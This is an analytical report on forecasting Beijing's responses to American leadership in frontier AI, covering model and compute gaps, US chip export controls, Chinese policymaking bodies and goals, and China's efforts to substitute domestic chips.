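# Forecasting China's responses to American leadership in frontier AI

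## The American lead in AI and the controls that protect it

The United States leads China in the most capable AI models and, by a much wider margin, in the chips that train and run them. Since October 2022 it has also restricted which advanced chips and chipmaking machines China may buy. Governments, companies and writers of AI scenarios therefore repeatedly have to forecast how Beijing will respond when the United States gains an advantage in AI or acts to defend one. The response depends on which advantage is at stake, so forecasting starts with measuring each advantage.

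### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, publish theirs, so anyone can download these open-weight models.

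Training and running AI models both take compute (processing power), which at this scale comes from specialised chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026). TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, and it prints its finest circuits with machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. China has its own companies for much of this work (Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them, and CXMT makes memory), but they trail the foreign leaders.

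This concentration gives the US government its leverage. An export control bans the sale or transfer of an item abroad or requires a licence for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. Because factories in Taiwan and Korea depend on American tools and software, BIS can require a licence for a chip that has never been in the United States.

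### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators most often measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find the American model that performed about as well as a new Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and inputs, found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, never by less than four or more than 14. Every model at the frontier in its data, which run to December 2025, was American.

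The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar answer with different tests. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. The method, borrowed from school examinations, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen to best fit all the results. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time.

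DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate differs mostly because it used different tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included non-public tests such as PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. There was almost no gap in mathematics contests, where both models score close to full marks. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but a list of tests fixed in advance is still better evidence than one a developer selects for its own model.

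Much the same thing happened with the next Chinese releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, though the lag in cyber skills was only four. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Government testing reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

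Gaps given as percentages are more misleading than gaps given in months. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. Stanford's number is a difference in Arena scores, as Fortune (2026) explained, which come from people who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Leading models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the Elo formula the American model would win about 56 votes in 100. That is real evidence of which chatbot people prefer, but it has little bearing on whether a model can finish a long engineering job. The percentage also has no fixed meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it without changing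 any votes.

The newest scores suggest the opposite. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. It had ranked fourth until the end of October, when Artificial Analysis introduced harder tasks and more non-public tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) thinks the new tests probably exposed a gap that the old ones had missed. That seems right, and it fits CAISI's findings with PortBench. At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

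Six to nine months is a reasonable working range for the American lead in released models in late 2026. The gap is smaller in chat and contest mathematics and larger in unfamiliar software work. Epoch AI's four-month figure, which is also cited, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models rather than between countries.

Chinese models may be close to American ones partly because they depend on them. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation when it uses a model's outputs. Analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, that this is not the only explanation. The dependence matters for forecasting because China could lose this source of capability. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026)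 argue that a better question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what China builds from its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, which a count of months combines.

None of these measurements covers unreleased models. The leading American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Chinese labs may too. The gap between the best models in existence could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between the best on sale, though larger is more likely because of the American advantage in compute.

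### How large the compute gap is

Compute is easier to count, and the usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Analysts convert another chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's, normally at 8-bit precision, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. BIS uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

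According to specifications from Epoch AI, Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia's current B300 performs 13,500 trillion, for a TPP of 54,000, and its H100, from 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000. Huawei's best chip thus has about half the TPP of the H100 and less than a sixth that of the B300.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% given the estimate's uncertainty. These performance comparisons use theoretical peaks, which don't account for memory, the links between chips, or software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the gap wider in practice.

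China's share of the world's AI compute is another matter, because China also owns a great many Nvidia chips. Published estimates run from 5% to 15%, and most of the spread comes from what each one counts:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, by the estimate of Epoch AI. This leaves out smuggled chips.
- About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This figure rests on customs records, goes by location and not by owner, and includes the chips that China makes itself.
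- China has around 11% when the unit is electricity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's ownership data. Weaker chips need more power for the same work, which probably explains most of the difference from 5%.
- China had 15% of the performance of the world's large chip clusters in May 2025, and the United States about three-quarters, in an older count by Epoch AI.

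The cluster count depends on which sites researchers can find. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used similar data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is thin. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illicitly by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Estimates of chips inside China also exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. American rules generally permitted such rentals when Epoch AI made its smuggling estimate.

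The best single figure for late 2026 is probably the 10%, since it is recent and covers Chinese-made chips. That share is spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about two and a half times a year, so China must add compute at that pace just to keep its share.

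A compute gap of seven to one can exist alongside a model gap of only several months, because a Chinese lab can put most of its chips into one or two models, train them more efficiently, and follow methods that already work elsewhere. It has more difficulty than an American rival in serving hundreds of millions of customers, running large numbers of AI agents at once, and trying many experiments in parallel. Benchmark scores don't measure these disadvantages.

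### The controls since 2022

The idea of using chips as leverage was circulating well before ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the later policy back to the commission's report. These are the main measures since then:

- October 2022: BIS required licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make such chips.
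- October 2023: Nvidia had brought out versions with slower links between chips, which slipped under the limits. BIS rewrote the test around TPP, with a main threshold of 4,800, and caught them.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more companies on its list of buyers that need a licence.
- January to May 2025: the departing Biden administration wrote a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.
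- April to August 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 rule, and then allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second quarter, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted from the company's results.
- December 2025 to March 2026: Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The US Treasury takes a 25% cut, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a data vendor's briefing.
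- From May 2026: Washington moved to close a route that ran through Chinese firms' overseas units, as Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reported.
- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips over a network, which also extends chip licensing to five more countries. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, described it two days later, as Trump arrived in China with a trade truce due to expire on 10 January.

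The controls have not tightened steadily, because American officials have disagreed about their purpose. Biden's officials wanted to slow China down. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every reason to build its own chips. A change in American policy can shift the compute gap faster than Chinese chip production can, so a forecast that treats the current rules as fixed is also a prediction about American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in a single year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so that shipment would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

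### Why "the lead" is more than one quantity

The American lead in AI has several parts, and Beijing does not always try to shrink them. China trails furthest in compute, yet in early 2026 the Chinese state did not rush to import Nvidia's H200 chips, whatever its reasons. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March. It then reportedly halted production because it was still waiting for Beijing to approve the imports, according to the Institute for Progress. In mid-March it announced a restart after getting approvals.

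Different American moves also put pressure on different people in China. A chip rule stops goods and services that Chinese companies are paying for. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, can respond with its own trade measures, and it threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule. A new American model hurts Chinese labs commercially but doesn't block any trade. If officials react, they may provide money or easier access to chips some months later, and that is hard to tie to any one release. A security scandal, such as an accusation that a Chinese company stole model weights, calls first for a denial and perhaps for new limits on who may travel or talk to foreigners. Such a scandal may not change the gap in models or compute.

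A forecaster should therefore specify the American action and the quantity it changes before estimating the probability of a Chinese response. A prediction that MOFCOM will announce a new export restriction within 30 days of the remote-access rule taking effect can be scored, while a prediction that China will respond to falling behind in AI is too vague to score.

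## Finding out who decides in China and what they want

Forecasters who predict a Chinese measure should name the body with the power to take it. The Communist Party's leaders set the direction and settle big disputes. Ministries hold most legal powers, cities and provinces control much of the land and money, and companies, many of them private, build the models and chips. These groups often want different things from AI.

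### Who holds which powers

Xi Jinping heads the Party's seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which ranks above the government. Ministries answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, but some also serve Party commissions. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the science ministry became the office of the Party's Central Commission on Science and Technology after a 2023 reorganisation, and that people there now compare it to the White House science office.

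| Body | What it can do | What it tends to want |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Set priorities, overrule ministries, approve serious retaliation | Growth, self-reliance, no threat to Party rule |
| State Council | Issue national policies and assign them to ministries | Growth and jobs |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Lead the AI Plus policy, steer computing and data projects, review foreign investment for security | Coordinated building, Chinese suppliers |
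| Commerce ministry (MOFCOM) | License or ban exports, blacklist foreign companies | Bargaining power |
| Science ministry | Plan research strategy and reform | Breakthroughs in basic technology |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Promote industrial AI, do technical work for regulators | Strong Chinese manufacturers |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulate online content, data and public AI services | Control over what AI tells the public |
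| Ministry of State Security | Investigate and detain people in espionage cases | Secrecy |
| Local governments | Offer land, power and subsidies | Investment and local champions |
| Huawei, SMIC | Design and manufacture chips | A protected home market |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Train models, choose how to release them | The best chips available, customers abroad |

The last column is an inference from each body's duties and behaviour, because outsiders don't see these bodies argue. Even the formal powers are an incomplete guide to who decides, since Sheehan mentions a coordinating role in AI policy that Beijing never made public.

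Authority over AI also shifts between agencies. When China adopted its first national AI plan in 2017, the science ministry coordinated the work and the CAC had only a marginal part, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chatbots gave the CAC a larger role because they produce text for the public, which the CAC regulates. It led the 2023 rules on generative AI but had to compromise. Its April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, which six other agencies co-signed in July, called for companies to take effective steps to improve the data and exempted systems not offered to the public.

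In an essay for the think tank CIRSD, Sheehan calls the route from expert debate to formal rule the "policy funnel". Scholars and companies argue over an idea, Party ideology shapes it, and a ministry writes it into a regulation. A forecaster who follows Chinese expert debate will therefore often see a regulation coming. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) also reject the common picture of a purely top-down system.

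### How one policy moved through the system

AI Plus is a policy to use AI throughout the economy, and its history gives a rough idea of the usual pace of policymaking. The premier announced it in March 2024, and the State Council published the full document 17 months later, in August 2025. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) summarizes its targets as 70% adoption of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The NDRC took the lead in carrying it out.

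On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology, and ordered full implementation. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026) counts 19 measures in five areas. On 22 October People's Daily printed a separate document from the Party and State Council general offices on one of those areas, joining scientific to industrial innovation. The State Council's General Office published a document on jobs on 23 October. It has 18 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), including a mechanism to assess the risks to employment as companies adopt AI.

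Provinces, cities and companies make the remaining decisions. According to the passage that the business outlet Yicai printed on 9 October, the leadership wants the locations of national test centres for industrial AI to suit local conditions, so cities will probably compete to host them. Companies decide what to build and what to buy.

Work on documents like these starts many months before they appear, so a forecaster who matches each new Chinese plan to last month's American model will find connections that aren't there. Trade retaliation can be much faster, because MOFCOM already has the legal powers to impose it. The United States tightened its chip controls on 2 December 2024, and the next day MOFCOM banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

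### Where interests diverge

Chips divide these groups most clearly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around Shanghai's annual AI conference, found that in mid-2026 Chinese AI labs still wanted more high-end chips and were losing engineering time adapting their models to Chinese ones. Several people there named American export controls and blacklists, not tariffs, as their main grievance. Huawei, however, sells the chips those labs have to adapt to, so it gains customers from every restriction on Nvidia, whichever government imposes it.

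Labs also gain from publishing their work and from letting staff travel and talk to foreigners, but security officials see each of these as a way for secrets to leak. Trade officials value a restriction most while they can still offer to lift it.

Different motives can produce the same decision. When Beijing was slow to approve imports of Nvidia's H200 in early 2026, it may have been protecting Huawei, worrying about the security of American chips, or withholding approval to use in a negotiation. How such a delay ends is better evidence of the motive. Approval right after an American concession would suggest bargaining, while requiring buyers to also take a quota of Chinese chips would suggest protection.

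### What Beijing wants from AI

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superhuman AI. AGI means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. Other proposed aims include wide use of AI, self-reliance, and the security of the regime.

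The case that China is racing to build AGI has become stronger in the past year. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* relies on the translation of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which was a safe reading in 2017. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so that reading is no longer tenable. This is good evidence that AGI is now an approved goal, but weaker evidence that it is a priority, because a Five-Year Plan mentions a very large number of goals.

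In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* went further. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Its evidence includes a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Wu's company sells computing power, and his speech is evidence about Alibaba rather than the government. Kyle Chan of Brookings treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions among Chinese developers, most of whom compete on efficiency, adoption and robots.

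Beijing's behaviour also suggests that it is not in a short sprint to superhuman AI. A government that expected such AI to settle the contest within two or three years would have strong reasons to let its best labs buy every good chip on offer and to concentrate those chips in a few places. Beijing instead left H200 purchases waiting for approval, and China's computing power is spread over many sites. Beijing could still be running a longer race on Chinese chips.

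Wide use of AI is the goal that the most documents support. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and American Affairs suggests that Beijing may sincerely prefer its goals rather than be settling for second place. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, argued that the AI Plus document contains nothing about AGI or chips because the government cares more about adoption. He is wrong about chips, since the part of the document on computing power supports breakthroughs in AI chips. The October 2026 order also calls for breakthroughs in "core technologies" and a better supply of compute. Adoption is the main theme, but the leadership has never given up its other goals.

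The evidence that Beijing values self-reliance is that it will make sacrifices for it. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. That effort is taking up engineering time at the labs. If Beijing only wanted to get as much AI into as many factories as quickly as possible, it would welcome American chips.

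Regime security explains the limits China sets on AI better than it explains China's goals for AI. The October order also requires systems for monitoring AI technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The translator David Cowhig (2026) collects related texts in *2026*, including one on a national collection of training data meant to keep Chinese models ideologically sound. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which fits a system where many companies compete within limits the state sets. The compromise over the 2023 rules suggests that the state may relax these limits when they would slow growth too much.

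The accounts overlap, but they lead to different forecasts. Suppose an American lab releases a model far ahead of anything in China:

- If Beijing is racing, it should direct money and scarce chips to one or two labs, approve more chip imports, and guard those labs' model weights.
- If it mainly wants wide use, little should change except perhaps new support for adoption.
- If self-reliance comes first, more money should go to Huawei and SMIC, and limits on foreign chips should stay even though labs complain.
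- If regime security comes first, the CAC or the Ministry of State Security should impose new limits on models or people, even at a cost to progress.

The goal of wide AI use probably best predicts Beijing's ordinary policy, and the goal of self-reliance best predicts what it does when it must choose between speed now and independence later. The idea of a race to AGI describes a few Chinese companies well, but it describes the state less well. A named state AGI programme with its own budget, or an order that moved most of the country's best chips to one lab, would be a good reason to change that view.

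Public documents provide only limited support for this kind of judgement. They show what officials have permission to fund, who leads, and which targets local officials will have to report on. They rarely show which goal takes priority when two conflict, and they would not mention a secret programme. Chinese regulators also give companies unpublished oral instructions, known as window guidance. Speeches for foreigners need extra care because Beijing is also seeking influence over global rules. *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Xi used the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to back a new intergovernmental AI body and offer measures for developing countries.

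### How to read an official statement

Most Chinese responses to American measures start as a statement, and most of the wording is standard. Four questions pick out the parts that matter:

1. Who issued it? The Foreign Ministry can protest, but MOFCOM controls exports. A spokesperson's answer to a question also carries less weight than a formal announcement.
2. Which law does it name as the basis for a measure? A ministry that is acting, and not just threatening to act, normally cites the law that lets it.
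3. Does it set a date, either for the measure or for the other side to comply?
4. Does it leave room for talks?

MOFCOM's response to the American ban on DeepSeek is a good test. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products, or other companies' products built with its models, and requires them to remove any they have. The order dates from late July, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The department's stated concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. Also on 19 October, Washington sanctioned five Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets.

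China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued two answers on 20 October. Beijing Review's reprint wrongly gives the date as 21 October. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) merged the two answers into one English story, which doesn't name DeepSeek and contains an unconditional promise of "all necessary measures".

In its Chinese text on DeepSeek, MOFCOM promised those measures only if an act "substantively" harms China's interests, and it didn't say that the ban had done so. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) kept this condition in English. MOFCOM cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law only as proof that China protects data. It set no deadline, and it asked Washington to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue.

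The other answer, on the trade-secret sanctions, was firmer. In the text that National Business Daily printed, MOFCOM urged Washington to correct its mistake soon and said that "otherwise" it would take necessary measures, without mentioning talks. Those measures would follow if Washington left the sanctions in place, which was the likely outcome.

| | Chip loopholes, 4 June 2026 | DeepSeek ban, 20 October 2026 | Trade-secret sanctions, 20 October 2026 | Mineral ban, 3 December 2024 |
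|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Spokesperson's answer | Spokesperson's answer | Spokesperson's answer | Formal announcement |
| Law cited for a measure | None | None | None | Export Control Law |
| Date set | None | None | None | In force the same day |
| Threat | None | If US acts do substantive harm | If the US doesn't reverse course | The ban itself |
| Offer of talks | None | Yes, the AI dialogue | None | None |

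*China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (Global Times, 2026) reports the June response, which is a useful baseline because it was only a protest. Both October responses went a step further but stopped well short of the mineral ban. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry also protested on 20 October, but promised only to safeguard Chinese companies' rights. The phrase "all necessary measures" carries little information by itself, because MOFCOM had already used it in July about American plans to investigate Chinese AI companies.

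The circumstances also suggested that China would show restraint. DeepSeek's models are mostly free, so it loses little revenue if American civilian agencies stop using them. Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-November, and Ryan Hass of Brookings told the New York Times that Beijing wanted to prolong a "fragile stability" (quoted in The Business Times, *AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026). On 20 October, a reasonable forecast would have put the chance of a new Chinese measure explicitly aimed at the DeepSeek order within 30 days at perhaps 5%, and the chance of one aimed at the trade-secret sanctions somewhat higher.

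### Mistakes that show up in forecasts

The most common mistake is to treat China as a single actor with a single motive, as in "China needs chips, so it will give up something valuable to get them." Chinese labs do need chips, but Huawei gains from the shortage, and the officials who would have to approve the deal may care more about independence. Replacing "China" with the name of the body that would have to act often exposes the problem. If no body has both the power and a reason to act, the forecast probability should be lower.

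Forecasters also mistake a company's choice for a state order. They may read the open-weight releases of DeepSeek and Moonshot as a national strategy that Beijing could end. Beijing approves of open models, but companies publish weights to win users and developers, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models private while publishing others. A forecast that Chinese models will stay open until Beijing decides otherwise overlooks the more likely possibility that a company will close its best model to earn more from it. Forecasters can also mistake a state order for a company's choice, because a company that stops buying a foreign chip may be following window guidance, or informal instructions from officials.

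Timing can also make unrelated measures look like retaliation. On 16 October, three days before the DeepSeek order became public, MOFCOM proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Counting every Chinese measure from that week as retaliation would make this look like a strong response to the DeepSeek ban. Beijing could have known about the order since July, but ministries usually need longer than that to draft a list of 23 technologies. A measure should count as a response only if officials tie it to the American action, or if it follows that action and affects the same companies or goods.

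## Estimating how far China can do without American chips

China's main industrial response to American chip controls is substitution. Chinese companies buy domestic chips where they can, and they design data centres and models that need fewer advanced chips. The extent of this substitution affects most other forecasts, because a control does less harm once China can replace what it blocks. In late 2026, Chinese chips probably provide about two-fifths of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The rest comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, that these companies bought legally, rent abroad or obtained through smuggling.

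### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same figure. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026. The other Chinese makers are well behind in computing power. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million chips from nine of them, led by Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, but together those chips have only as much computing power as about 200,000 H100s. The 1.25 million Ascends that Huawei had made by the end of 2025 have as much as about 700,000 H100s.

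Cambricon may grow fastest among the smaller makers. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports JP Morgan's estimate that Cambricon would get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, up from 30,000 at most in 2025. The same analysts think a chip takes about eight months from the start of manufacturing to final assembly. If China decided to make more chips in response to an American rule in November 2026, the decision would therefore have little effect before July 2027.

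Demand for Huawei's AI chips is well ahead of supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, its best current chip, by 60% and blamed scarce components, as The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia. These would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and take up half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't meet demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months.

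Published comparisons of chip quality can mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the cheaper Ascend 950PR somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half an H100. The ratings probably differ because the 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, while the H100 performs about as many on 8-bit numbers, which is harder. On equal terms, Huawei is about four years behind. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with peak performance close to that of Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, at the end of 2028.

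### Manufacturing and memory

SMIC makes most of China's advanced chips, and it can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly this level until at least the end of the decade. More of SMIC's chips are also defective than TSMC's, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. This is probably why Huawei cut the size of each piece of computing silicon from about 665 square millimetres to 400 in its newest design.

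The number of chips SMIC can make is a smaller problem. Patel and colleagues estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that less than 10% of that capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend chips. Chinese companies had stocked up on chipmaking tools. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American restrictions six months late or not at all.

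Memory is the tighter limit, because CXMT has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers relied in 2025 on a stockpile of about 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the United States announcing its memory controls in December 2024 and enforcing them, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese buyers will probably rush to stockpile again whenever Washington announces a control in advance.

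Epoch AI thinks the stockpile will run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how much still depends on foreign parts:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, available in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

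The chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units but about two-fifths of the computing power, because a 910C has a higher rated performance than a 950.

The 950PR also shows how forecasts can go wrong when they assume a rival's chip designs won't change. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to support no more than 300,000 Ascends in 2026. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around it, and Epoch AI now expects Chinese memory of both kinds to support about 990,000. Because its memory is slower, the 950PR works best for reading a user's prompt and is less suited to generating the answer, which requires constant access to the model's weights.

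Even if China expands chip production quickly, it will remain far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could produce the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. An optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of computing silicon, which will reach the Ascend line in 2030 if it works. American controls don't cover most of the bonding tools needed for stacking, so these tools are an obvious target for a future rule.

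China's requests are consistent with this picture. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but did not ask for access to TSMC or better lithography machines. Looser memory controls are therefore the technical concession Beijing is most likely to seek again.

### Bigger clusters, cheap power and leaner models

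Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 chips in a rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384, and the company planned to ship a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. Inside Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest system, distant chips have to share links. Its performance depends on software that keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works. A bigger cluster makes each chip more useful for large jobs, but it doesn't increase China's supply of chips.

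Software for Chinese chips is especially weak in training. Epoch AI recounts that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. There has been some progress since. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also finds that Chinese chips are starting to power training runs. But in September 2026 the leading Chinese labs still mostly trained on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones to run the finished models. If a leading lab trained its best model entirely on Ascends, that would be strong evidence that substitution had reached training, its hardest stage.

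Large clusters of weak chips use a lot of electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. China can supply that power more easily than most countries, and a state programme called "East Data, West Computing" steers data centres towards the country's western regions. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the programme's target as 300 exaflops of national capacity by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). A participant in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects power shortages to slow the United States more than China after 2030. For now, cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it doesn't ease the chip shortage.

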